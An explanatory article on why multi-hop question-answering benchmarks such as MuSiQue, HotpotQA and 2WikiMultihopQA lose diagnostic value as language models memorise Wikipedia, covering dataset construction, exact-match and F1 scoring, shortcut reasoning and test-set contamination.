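# Why multi-hop question-answering benchmarks such as MuSiQue lose diagnostic value after release

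## Multi-hop questions, documents and scoring

Multi-hop question answering requires a system to combine two or more facts, usually from different documents, to answer a single question. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built large sets of such questions, mostly from Wikipedia, to benchmark systems that search and read. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) give a typical example in *MuSiQue*, the paper that introduced the dataset of that name: "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Answering it takes three steps. Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. Belfast and Northern Ireland are the bridge entities, the intermediate answers that link one step to the next.

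Suppose a language model gets this question with the twenty paragraphs that accompany it in the dataset. Three contain the facts it needs. The dataset marks these three, which researchers call the gold documents. The other seventeen are distractors. The model has to find the paragraph on Giles, get "Belfast" from it, find a paragraph that says where Belfast is, and then find the currency used there. If it answers "pound sterling", that looks like decent evidence that it can find facts in several documents and combine them.

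A model could reach the same answer as a careful reader, "pound sterling", without seeing the paragraphs. Giles was a loyalist paramilitary from Belfast who died there in 1998, and he has a Wikipedia article. A model trained on Wikipedia may remember where he died, and it will almost certainly know Northern Ireland's currency. A model that confuses his place of death with his birthplace would still answer correctly, because he was also born in Belfast. A model that has never come across him could guess from his name that he was British and infer the currency. *SynthWorlds* (2025), a later paper, also uses the question, its steps and its answer as a worked example in a prompt, so a model trained on research papers could have seen the question and answer together.

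### The datasets and their purpose

Researchers built multi-hop datasets to address a weakness in earlier tests. The standard test in 2016 was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions written by crowdworkers, each about one Wikipedia paragraph. The system saw that paragraph and had to pick out the answer. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) objected in *HotpotQA* that a system could answer most of these questions by matching them against a single sentence. They wanted a test that required the system to reason with information from more than one document and to identify the sentences it had relied on.

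Yang and colleagues built HotpotQA, a dataset of 112,779 two-hop questions. They showed crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs at a time and asked for a question that needed both. Most of the pairs came from hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of articles. Their example is a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, where the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. The remaining questions compare two things of the same kind, such as two basketball players. In a sample of 100 questions from the evaluation sets, Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs.

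*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions were generated by a program rather than written by crowdworkers. The program filled in question templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, and checked them against the matching Wikipedia summaries. Some questions use one of 28 logical rules, such as that the father of someone's father is their grandfather. For questions with a bridge entity, the program also checked that the first article named the bridge entity and did not contain the answer. This produced 192,606 questions. Most have two gold paragraphs, but questions that compare two entities through a linked entity for each, such as which of two films has the director who was born first, have four.

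MuSiQue, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022, is smaller but has longer chains, with 24,814 questions of two to four hops. Trivedi and colleagues started with single-hop questions from five existing datasets, including SQuAD, and looked for pairs where the answer to one question appears in another. They chained these together, filtered out chains that a model could answer by a shortcut, and paid crowdworkers to write each remaining chain as one natural question.

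Definitions of "hop" vary slightly. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the separate texts that a question requires, while Trivedi and colleagues count reasoning steps. Both counts come to three for the Giles question, and the difference seldom matters in these datasets. It matters more that all three datasets take their texts from Wikipedia. This was a sensible choice at the time because Wikipedia is free, well edited and full of links between articles. Developers routinely include it in the training data of language models for the same reasons.

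### Three ways of running the test

A system that answers questions from documents usually has two components. The retriever searches a collection and returns a few passages. The reader is the language model that receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. This combination is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The reader also has parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from training alone. The term comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can run the same questions in three settings, which differ in what the reader receives.

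In the closed-book setting, the reader gets only the question. The term comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, who compared it to an exam for which a student has to memorise the material beforehand. They trained several sizes of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions without any text to consult. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, closed-book accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, was 29.1% for the version with 220 million parameters and 50.1% for the version with 11 billion. Roberts and colleagues tested only single-hop trivia and left questions that require reasoning for later work.

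In the second setting, the reader receives a fixed set of paragraphs, with the gold documents shuffled among distractors, and no retriever is involved. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA supply ten paragraphs per question, and MuSiQue supplies twenty. The reader still has to work out which paragraphs matter, but the set contains all the evidence it needs.

Retrieval from a corpus removes that assurance. In Yang and colleagues' retrieval setting for HotpotQA, the system searches the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles, more than five million of them. On the same development questions, their baseline's score for word overlap with the right answer fell from 58 out of 100 with fixed paragraphs to 34 with retrieval. Nearly all of the loss came from questions with a bridge entity, where the score dropped from 59 to 30, while comparison questions dropped from 55 to 51. Yang and colleagues attribute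 this to the wording of the questions. A comparison question usually names both of the articles needed, whereas a bridge question may mention the singer of Radiohead without naming Thom Yorke. The drop between the two settings therefore mostly reflects how hard the search was.

The difficulty of retrieval also depends heavily on the size of the collection. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) still uses MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA to compare retrieval methods, but it searches only the pooled paragraphs of the validation questions, about 26,300 documents for MuSiQue and 56,700 for 2WikiMultihopQA. The MuSiQue pool is roughly 200 times smaller than the HotpotQA collection, so two results "with retrieval" may describe searches of very different difficulty. Even in this small pool, the five methods found only 61% to 70% of MuSiQue's gold documents, although *CONRAG* rewrote the questions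 so that each one named both ends of the chain, which should make the search easier.

A reader keeps its parametric knowledge when it is given documents, so it can supply facts that the retriever missed. If the retriever returns the paragraph on Giles but not the other two, the reader can supply Northern Ireland and the pound from memory, and the system gets credit for a three-hop answer. The reader can also answer from memory when the paragraphs are fixed, and a correct answer doesn't show whether it used the gold documents.

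*NanoKnow* (2026) compares how well small language models answer questions from training alone and with a supplied document, using models whose training text the researchers could search. Without documents, the larger models answered more of the questions, which came from SQuAD and from Natural Questions, a set of real web queries. Every model did much better when given a passage from its own training data that contained the answer, but on average the relative improvement was smaller for larger models. Because the questions are single-hop and the models are tiny by current standards, the experiment provides little evidence about how much a large model still gains from documents on MuSiQue. It does show that the benefit of a document depends on what the model has already learned, even when the document and the question stay the same.

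### Exact match and F1

The reference answers in these datasets are short (a name, a date or a few words), so a program can grade them. Nearly all published results use two scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues defined for SQuAD.

Exact match (EM) gives an answer a score of 1 if it is identical to the reference answer after both are normalised, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation usually means converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

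F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision, P, is the fraction of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference. Recall, R, is the fraction of words in the reference that also occur in the system's answer. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a model answers the Giles question with "the British pound", and the reference is "pound sterling". Normalisation leaves two words in the model's answer, "british" and "pound". One of these two words is in the reference, so P = 1/2. One of the reference's two words is in the answer, so R = 1/2. F1 is (2 × 1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5. Exact match is 0, although the answer is right. Other answers to the same question score as follows.

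| Answer | Correct? | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pound sterling. | yes | 1 | 1 |
| British pound sterling | yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| the British pound | yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| GBP | yes | 0 | 0 |
| euro | no | 0 | 0 |

Both scores treat "GBP" the same as "euro". Dataset builders reduce this problem by listing several acceptable answers, and the program keeps the best match, but a correct answer missing from the list can still score too low. The records in *musique-2hop*, a copy of MuSiQue data on the sharing site Hugging Face, have a field for these alternative answers.

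Roberts and colleagues examined 150 T5 answers that exact match had marked wrong on Natural Questions. Twenty were correct but worded differently, such as "April 15th" for "April 15", and another 20 were correct but missing from the list of accepted answers. A further 17 questions had no definite answer without knowing the date or article the questioner had in mind. When they dropped the unanswerable questions and corrected for the wrongly rejected answers, the model's score rose from the mid-thirties to 57.8. This score is extrapolated from a small sample, but the error is too large to ignore.

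The error also differs across the three settings. A reader given the right paragraph tends to copy its wording, and the reference answer often comes from that same paragraph, while a reader working from memory uses its own wording. Roberts and colleagues therefore expected exact match to underrate closed-book systems more than systems with documents. Part of the gain a benchmark shows when documents are added may come from closer phrasing rather than new knowledge.

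F1 can also be too generous, and multi-hop questions are especially prone to this. In one example from Ho and colleagues, the question is who was the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter, and the bridge entity is the 7th Earl's father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter. A system that skips the second hop and names the father matches five of the six words in the reference answer and earns an F1 of 0.83, which is higher than the score for "the British pound".

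People do not reach 100 on these scores. On SQuAD's test set, Rajpurkar and colleagues measured human performance at 77.0 for exact match and 86.8 for F1, with most mismatches caused by an extra phrase. Some newer papers, including *NanoKnow*, use a second language model to judge whether an answer is correct, which handles the "GBP" case but requires trusting the judge.

Whichever score researchers choose, they grade only the final answer, not where the model got it. For a while this did little harm. When Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to answer MuSiQue from the questions alone, its F1 was 4.6 out of 100, so a model that did well on the dataset had to be using the paragraphs. Language models have since learned far more of Wikipedia, and many could now give the answer "pound sterling" without the paragraphs, so a correct answer does not necessarily show that a model used them.

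## How MuSiQue was built to require its documents

Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue so that a model could do well only by reading the paragraphs and working through every step. They made this an explicit goal after several groups showed, in 2019 and 2020, that models and people could answer much of HotpotQA without combining information from different paragraphs.

### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

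To answer one HotpotQA question, a reader must give the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo protects. The reader is meant to find the paragraph on the reserve, learn that the animal is the bonobo, and then look up the bonobo's former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question is about an animal, so a reader can go straight to it and ignore the reserve. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, used this example to argue that whether a question is multi-hop depends on the evidence supplied with it as well as on its wording.

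To find out how common the problem was, they built a version of BERT, a Google language model from 2018, that read each paragraph separately and took its answer from the most promising one. It could not combine information across paragraphs, yet it scored 67 F1 on HotpotQA, when the best systems on the leaderboard scored just under 70. People did not need both gold paragraphs either. On a sample of bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when the researchers withheld one of the two gold ones.

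Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractors were too weak, as in the bonobo example. Another 26 contained redundant details, 8 were single-hop questions to begin with, and 4 had faulty answers. HotpotQA's creators had estimated that about 6% of questions needed only one paragraph. The estimates differ partly because Min and colleagues looked only at bridge questions and counted a question as single-hop if one hop was enough to answer it from the ten paragraphs provided. When they replaced the distractors with ones that fooled their model, its F1 fell to 47, but training on the new kind of distractor brought it back up to 60.

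Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, ran a similar test on single sentences. Their model scored each sentence on its own and still picked one containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions, against 5% for a random choice. They also tested WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset with multiple-choice answers, where a model given only the question and the options was right 59.7% of the time, about as often as several published systems that used the documents. So by 2019 there was already a multi-hop test that hardly needed its documents, though probably because of the list of options rather than the model's prior knowledge. For example, if a question asks for someone's employer and only one option is an organisation, a model can pick the answer by its type.

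These experiments showed that a restricted model could take shortcuts, but not how much ordinary models relied on them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out to measure this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* They defined disconnected reasoning as reaching an answer from separate subsets of the facts, without using one fact to select another. In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. A careful reader finds the year the Cold War started, 1947, and uses it to pick out India, but a model can skip that step and look for the one paragraph that mentions a country gaining independence.

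"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" introduced a probe that runs a model twice on a two-hop question, each time removing a different one of the two paragraphs needed to answer it, and keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is right, the model did not need to connect the paragraphs. XLNet, then a strong language model, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA. By the probe's measure, only 17.5 of those points came from combining facts, roughly the same as for a much simpler and older model, so most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA had come from better shortcuts.

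### Connected reasoning and the MuSiQue condition

In connected reasoning, by contrast, a model answers each step using the answers to the steps it depends on. Trivedi and colleagues explained with a short calculation why a dataset has to enforce this. If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets all k steps of a question right with probability p^k, which shrinks as k grows. If it instead ignores the earlier steps and answers only the last one, it succeeds with some probability r that does not fall with k.

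If a model gets each hop right with probability p = 0.8 and a shortcut finds the answer with probability r = 0.5, working through the steps succeeds with probability 0.64 for two hops, 0.51 for three and 0.41 for four. At four hops, the shortcut is more likely to succeed. Adding hops therefore doesn't make a dataset a better test of reasoning unless r is also low. The designers aimed to keep r below p^k, where k is the number of hops.

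They turned this aim into a condition on questions. Write a multi-hop question as a set of single-hop steps, where qᵢ is one step and aᵢ its answer. Let C be the paragraphs that come with the question, and let M be a strong question-answering model. The question satisfies the MuSiQue condition if both of these hold:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ, for every step i that depends on a step j

M(qᵢ; ∅) ≠ aᵢ, for every step i

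The first line rules out skipping steps. M must fail on a step when the answer to the previous step is hidden, even with all the paragraphs available. For the question about Billy Giles, M would be given "What currency is used in ___?" and the twenty paragraphs, and should not be able to answer "pound sterling".

The second line is a no-context requirement, where ∅ means that M gets no paragraphs. M should fail to answer where Giles died. It should also fail to answer what the currency of Northern Ireland is, even though the bridge entity is already filled in for that step.

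### Building the questions from the bottom up

HotpotQA's crowdworkers wrote whole multi-hop questions, which left the individual steps implicit. Trivedi and colleagues instead built MuSiQue's questions from single-hop questions, which they took from SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero Shot RE. They dropped single-hop questions that none of their trained models could answer even partly, since these were probably annotation errors, and kept only those whose paragraph had between 20 and 300 words.

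Next they looked for pairs of questions that could be combined. The answer to the first question had to be a named entity that appeared in the second question, the answer to the second could not appear in the first question, and the two questions had to come from different paragraphs. Because two people or places can share a name, they also used entity-linking software to check that both mentions referred to the same entity.

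The third stage, the disconnection filter, applied the MuSiQue condition. For the first question in each pair, the researchers trained two models to answer without any paragraph and kept the question if their average F1 was below 0.5. For the second question, they masked the bridge entity and gave two copies of Longformer-Large, a language model that can read long inputs, the gold paragraph and nine distractors. They kept the question if the average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or up to 0.75 if the models did not reliably identify the gold paragraph, which suggested a lucky answer. The filter let through 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the second, so in most candidate pairs a model could answer the second question without the answer to the first.

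The thresholds trade some strictness for a larger dataset. If one copy of the model answered a masked question perfectly and the other failed, the average was 0.5, and the question could still pass. The filter departed further from the condition because, for simplicity, Trivedi and colleagues enforced the no-context requirement only on the first question of each pair. They built longer questions by linking pairs, so every step was the first question of some pair and had to pass the test, except the last step, which produces the answer. The Giles question would still qualify if a model could name Northern Ireland's currency from its training, as long as the model could not identify Northern Ireland without the paragraphs.

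The linked pairs formed six patterns with two to four hops. Some are chains, and in others two branches supply the entities for a later step. The researchers then split the questions so that no training question shared a single-hop question, an answer to any step or a gold paragraph with the validation or test questions. A few overlaps seem to remain. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses MuSiQue to train a model on questions composed of simpler ones, excludes 22 of the 19,938 training questions because they match a validation question or one of its steps.

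Trivedi and colleagues then gave each question its twenty paragraphs. HotpotQA's distractors came from Wikipedia at large, but MuSiQue's were the gold paragraphs of other single-hop questions in the pool, so a model couldn't spot that question's gold paragraphs by their style or subject. The team searched for distractors using the text of the question's steps with the bridge entities removed, which favoured paragraphs that looked relevant to a reader who had skipped a step.

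Finally, crowdworkers rewrote each set of steps as one natural question without naming the bridge entities, and discarded pairs that did not fit together. The process was not perfect. *Sufficient Context* (2024) used a language model to judge whether the supplied texts in several datasets were enough to answer the question, and MuSiQue's paragraphs passed less often than expected, given that they should always include the gold documents. The judge may have wrongly failed some of them, but some questions may need a fact that no paragraph states outright.

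The result was MuSiQue-Ans, the set of answerable questions that most papers call "MuSiQue". A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with an unanswerable copy. The wording is the same, but the researchers made sure that the answer to one step appeared in none of the copy's paragraphs. A model has to decide whether the paragraphs are sufficient and answer only if they are. It gets credit only if it judges both the original and the copy correctly. In a check of 50 cases, one of the researchers agreed with the label 45 times.

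### The scores in 2022

To compare the three datasets fairly, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 questions from each. Some models lacked information they should have needed. For example, they saw no paragraphs, no question, or only one paragraph. The others could in principle do the whole task. Three crowdworkers also answered each of 125 questions per dataset. The "human score" is the score for their most common answer, and the "upper bound" is the score for the best of the three. All figures are answer F1 on the validation questions.

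| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning (the 2020 probe) | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Best multi-hop model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Human score | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Human upper bound | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

MuSiQue was much harder to answer by shortcuts than the other two. The question-only scores are the most relevant here, and MuSiQue's 4.6 is very low. MuSiQue has no comparison questions, many of which name both possible answers, and this probably explains part of the difference. But its one-paragraph score was 32.0, about two thirds of the best score, so shortcuts within the paragraphs remained.

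Scores by number of hops fit the p^k argument well. The best model, which split each question into steps and answered them in turn, had an F1 of 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. A success rate of 0.76 per step would give 58, 44 and 33. Another model, which read everything at once and answered directly, scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, as one would expect if it mostly answered the last step. The comparison is rough because F1 averages are not probabilities, and questions with more hops may differ in other ways.

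Trivedi and colleagues also rebuilt the dataset without some of its safeguards. Without the disconnection filter, F1 rose from 32.0 to 59.2 for the one-paragraph model and from 42.3 to 60.6 for the model that read everything at once. The comparison is slightly uneven because a language model, rather than crowdworkers, phrased the questions in the unfiltered version.

The split between training and test questions mattered even more. With an ordinary random split, the model given everything at once scored 87.3 and the one-paragraph model 85.1. A model given no question scored 69.5, up from 3.4, because the same paragraphs and answers kept recurring and it had learned which answer tended to go with which paragraph. MuSiQue's difficulty in 2022 depended heavily on the relevant facts being absent from models' training data.

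Models that relied on shortcuts scored close to zero on MuSiQue-Full. The one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 on the answerable test questions to 2.3 under the paired scoring, and the question-only model scored 0. The best multi-hop model also fell, from 52.3 to 34.8.

### A requirement that depends on the model

M in the MuSiQue condition stands for a particular model, in practice chiefly Longformer-Large, which came out in 2020 and has a few hundred million parameters. Models of this sort, with a certain amount of training, had failed on the steps of each question the filter accepted, but that does not show that every model would fail.

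A question that passed the filter could later fail it, even without a newer kind of model. After finishing the dataset, Trivedi and colleagues estimated how many validation questions would pass again if they trained the filter's models on the final training set. They found that only 87.7% of the first questions in a pair and 79.0% of the second ones would.

The careful split prevents a model from picking up test answers in MuSiQue's own training set, but not from learning the same facts elsewhere beforehand. Trivedi and colleagues foresaw one version of this problem. In the dataset's online documentation, they warn that the single-hop questions behind the test set may also appear in the training sets of SQuAD and the four other sources, and they publish a list of the ones to avoid. A researcher who trains on SQuAD can exclude those questions, but the list is of little use to a developer who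 trains on all of Wikipedia, because the articles contain the same facts.

Min and colleagues argued that being multi-hop is a property of a question together with its evidence. Whether a question requires its documents also depends on the model answering it. The Giles question requires its paragraphs for a model with no information about Giles, but not for one that can recall where he died. The question, the paragraphs and the reference answer have not changed since 2021, but later models answer a growing share of such questions closed-book.

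Trivedi and colleagues' 2020 measure already depended on the model tested, though they didn't dwell on this. They defined how easily models can cheat on a dataset as the probe score of "the strongest available model", so the value can change when a stronger model is released. This was reasonable at the time. The designers were mainly worried about guessable questions and overlap between training and test sets, and they dealt with both. But whether MuSiQue requires its documents depends on the model, and papers that choose the dataset because it requires them are relying on tests from around 2021.

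Researchers now sometimes state this requirement in the prompt. For MuSiQue, *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) instructs the model to use only the 18 documents provided and to report when they do not contain the answer. The model's score does not show whether it followed these instructions, though it may well have.

MuSiQue-Full is a partial exception. The twins have identical questions and differ only in their paragraphs, so a model without the paragraphs receives the same input twice. If it always gives the same response to the same input, it must misclassify one twin and score 0 on the pair. If it tosses a coin for each twin, it classifies both correctly only one time in four. This holds for every model, including future ones, however many answers it has memorized. But the twins protect only the test of whether the paragraphs are sufficient. A model could still use the paragraphs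 to classify a question as answerable and then take the answer from memory. Researchers also often leave out the unanswerable twins, as in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, which evaluates only on the 2,417 answerable validation questions.

### Can a model still skip steps?

One could still defend MuSiQue as a test of reasoning by arguing that, although many questions no longer meet the no-context requirement, they still meet the no-skipping requirement, which depends less on what a model knows. "What currency is used in ___?" has dozens of possible answers, and no amount of training will reveal which is right while the country is missing. A model that answers the Giles question without documents would still have to get from Giles to Belfast to Northern Ireland from memory.

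This defence is reasonable, and it may be right for questions with an ambiguous last step. But the filter's test was too narrow to support it fully. The filter removed the bridge entity completely, while the finished question describes it, as in "where Billy Giles died". A model can associate Giles with Britain and Britain with the pound without working out that he died in Belfast. The filter did not test for this shortcut, which was of little use to a model that had barely heard of Giles.

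This kind of shortcut is common in at least one other dataset. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that 85% of the questions in an earlier two-hop set were open to shortcuts, for example because the first entity and the answer often appear in the same texts. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that when models answer MuSiQue questions correctly, their internal states show a direct dependence between the subject of the question and the final answer. This is consistent with the models skipping the bridge entity, but it doesn't prove that they did.

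More direct evidence comes from HotpotQA. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, about 1,000 questions along with their separate steps. The model failed at least one step in about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly. For older models that had been trained on HotpotQA, the share was close to half. Llama-2-13B seems to have skipped steps less often than the older models, but it still skipped some.

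Bhuiya and colleagues also added false paragraphs that formed a complete but wrong chain, such as one that named a different arena for the same ice hockey team and gave that arena's seating capacity. This lowered the F1 of Llama-2-70B from 68 to 53 and that of GPT-3.5 from 77 to 53. Models that relied only on memory would have been harder to mislead, so these models were using the paragraphs. For Llama-2-70B, complete false chains did more damage than unconnected false paragraphs, as expected of a model that follows chains. For GPT-3.5, the unconnected paragraphs did slightly more damage.

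A correct answer is also a poor guide to whether a model understands how the steps fit together. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) scored nine models on MuSiQue, both for recovering the links between steps and for the final answer. In the Qwen3 family of open models, the link score rose from 0.81 for the model with 8 billion parameters to 0.99 for the one with 32 billion, while answer F1, measured in a separate setting, fell from 0.50 to 0.42. The real improvement in link recovery was smaller, because formatting problems lowered the smaller model's score, which was about 0.92 with a different prompt.

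The 2020 probe no longer gives a clear result on this question. When Bhuiya and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a HotpotQA version of the probe, with the bridging paragraph missing, its F1 was 44, compared with 69 on a set of original questions. They read this as evidence of shortcuts, but the model could equally have remembered the missing fact and connected it properly to the paragraph it still had. Trivedi and colleagues had acknowledged in 2020 that their probe would unfairly penalise a model for using facts it already knew. This was a minor problem for XLNet, but when a model has learned much of Wikipedia, researchers cannot use the probe to tell whether it skipped a step or remembered the missing fact unless they also find out which facts it knows.

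## The difference between leaked test questions and learned source texts

A model that correctly answers the Billy Giles question without being given any paragraphs may have seen the question in training, learned the facts behind it, trained on similar questions, or guessed. The score is the same in all four cases, but each supports a different conclusion about the model.

### Four routes to "pound sterling"

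A leaked copy of the question is the simplest explanation. Trivedi and colleagues' paper prints the question and its answer, so a model trained on the paper could answer "pound sterling" from memory without having learned anything else about Giles. This is test-set contamination, meaning that the training data included the test questions, with or without their answers.

A model can also answer because of source-text exposure, which means its training data included the documents behind the questions, whether or not it included the questions themselves. Such a model may never have seen the Giles question, but it has learned the relevant facts from Wikipedia and can use them to answer, either step by step or by a shortcut.

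Training on related questions is a third possibility. Suppose the Giles question is in MuSiQue's validation set. The dataset is split carefully enough that a model can't learn where Giles died from the training questions, but it can learn that such questions go from a person to a place to a country to a currency, and that the expected answer is a short phrase. This alone may raise a closed-book score, since exact match penalises long explanations. Synthetic questions can also teach the facts themselves. If a developer has a language model write practice questions from Wikipedia articles, the article on Giles could easily yield "Where did Billy Giles die?", which is almost exactly the first step of the test question. The developer would then have trained the model on a fact required for the test without copying the test.

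Finally, a model can guess from the wording of the question, which asks for a currency and gives a British-sounding name. Such guesses seldom worked on MuSiQue in 2021, but a newer model may be better at them.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask a different question, such as what currency people use where Oscar Wilde died. A model that only memorised the Giles question gets no help from it here. A model that guesses from English-sounding names will probably say sterling, which is wrong because Wilde died in Paris. A model that learned about Wilde from Wikipedia can answer "the euro". A memorised answer is therefore evidence about that one question, while an answer assembled from learned facts reflects knowledge, and perhaps reasoning, that the model can use on other questions.

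Arbitrary reference answers are another clue to whether a model has seen the test questions. Another example in Trivedi and colleagues' paper asks when Napoleon occupied the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died, without naming either woman. The city is Vienna and the reference answer is 1805, but Napoleon occupied Vienna again in 1809. A model answering from knowledge of the history could reasonably give either year. One answer of "1805" is weak evidence, but if a model matched the reference answer on many questions like this, leaked questions would be the most likely explanation.

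The distinction matters much less to someone testing a retriever, because a reader model that has either memorised the question or learned the facts can answer even when the retriever returns nothing useful.

### An early case: GPT-3

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report that they tried to remove benchmark text from the training data, but a bug left some of it in and retraining was too expensive, so they measured the overlap instead. For each benchmark, they chose a length of between 8 and 13 words, based on the length of its examples, and marked an example as "dirty" if any run of that many words also occurred in a training document. They then compared GPT-3's score on the whole benchmark with its score on the clean examples. A lower score on the clean examples would suggest that the overlap had inflated the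 result.

More than 90% of the examples were dirty in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, three reading-comprehension datasets that ask questions about a passage the model receives.

| Dataset | Questions | Clean questions | F1 on all | F1 on clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC | 7,353 | 38 | 44.3 | 54.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 11,873 | 737 | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| DROP | 9,536 | 638 | 36.5 | 29.5 |

The differences are in both directions and are hard to interpret because so few clean questions remain. Brown and colleagues therefore inspected overlaps by hand, and in every one they checked, the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. They concluded that GPT-3 had gained only background information and could not have memorised the answer to a specific question. They attributed DROP's lower clean score to the remaining questions being of a slightly different kind.

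This defence is reasonable for those three results because the prompt included the passage anyway. A model that has read the passage before may have some advantage, but it still has to do the task. The defence fails when the passage is not in the prompt and the test is meant to measure whether a system can find it, because the "background information" then includes the answer.

The same analysis covers a test of this sort, TriviaQA, which GPT-3 answered closed-book. 83% of the questions were clean, meaning that a search of the training data did not find the wording of the test example. GPT-3 got 71.3% of the clean questions right, against 71.2% of all of them. It must have learned most of those answers from its training data, since the answer to a clean question could still appear there in different wording.

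Brown and colleagues also found leaked test questions in GPT-3's training data. It contained 132 schemas from the Winograd test, in which a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. The schemas were in a different format from the one used for testing. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the whole test and 86.2% on the clean part. The leak made a difference of two or three points at most, whereas GPT-3 learned enough from ordinary web text to answer most of TriviaQA.

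### Two uses of the word "contamination"

Researchers disagree about whether exposure to source texts counts as contamination. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as the inclusion of evaluation data in a model's pretraining corpus in a way that compromises the results. On this view, a model trained on Wikipedia's text about Giles is not contaminated. Pretraining is partly meant to teach facts, and a test of knowledge should not penalise a model for using them.

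*LatestEval* (2023) uses the word "contamination" more broadly. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, which tends to be low for text the model has seen. It compares the perplexity of benchmark examples with that of older Wikipedia text, which developers commonly use for training, and of Wikipedia text written after the models' release. On QuAC and BoolQ, the benchmark text was about as predictable to the models as the old Wikipedia text and much more predictable than the new text, which *LatestEval* treats as a signal of contamination. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) reports similar results for GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA. But the passages in these benchmarks come from Wikipedia and make up most of each example, so a model that had never seen the test questions could produce the same result.

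The narrow definition is hard to maintain in practice. Sainz and colleagues' database lists QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP as contaminated for GPT-3. These entries apparently come from overlap counts by Brown and colleagues, who had traced the overlap to source passages. The same counts have therefore been used both as evidence of contamination and as an example of a false alarm.

For a test of reading or general knowledge, it seems right to count only leaked questions as contamination. In a test of retrieval, learned source texts have the same effect as leaked questions, since either lets the model answer without the documents. Using one word for both is still unhelpful, because they need different repairs. New questions about the same pages would restore a test whose questions have leaked, but a model that has learned the pages may answer the new questions just as easily. It is clearer to reserve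 "test-set contamination" for leaked questions and to call the shared effect "knowledge leakage", meaning that a model can answer a question without the documents it was meant to need.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to look for leaked questions is to search the training data for them. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index for 46 terabytes of text, mostly from the web. The index is based on a compressed, sorted list of positions in the text, so a search takes seconds without scanning the whole corpus.

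To check a test question, they cut it into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, each starting one word after the last, and look for an exact match for each piece. The score is

η = (pieces that occur in the corpus) / (all pieces)

Xu and colleagues call a question clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between. In DCLM-baseline, a large open training corpus drawn from web crawls, 27.7% of the sampled questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, were dirty. They then had a language model sort the dirty entries from all their benchmarks. It judged that 82.6% of those in DCLM-baseline had both the question and the correct answer exactly as in the benchmark. Another 10.9% had the question without its answer, which should help a model much less.

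This is good evidence of leaked items, but searching for the question cannot show whether a model has seen the source texts. The facts behind the Giles question are in separate articles, none of which needs to contain the question's wording, because a crowdworker wrote it for the dataset. A model could have trained on all of these articles even if the search finds no match. The Giles question is also only 45 characters long, so it contains no 50-character piece to search for.

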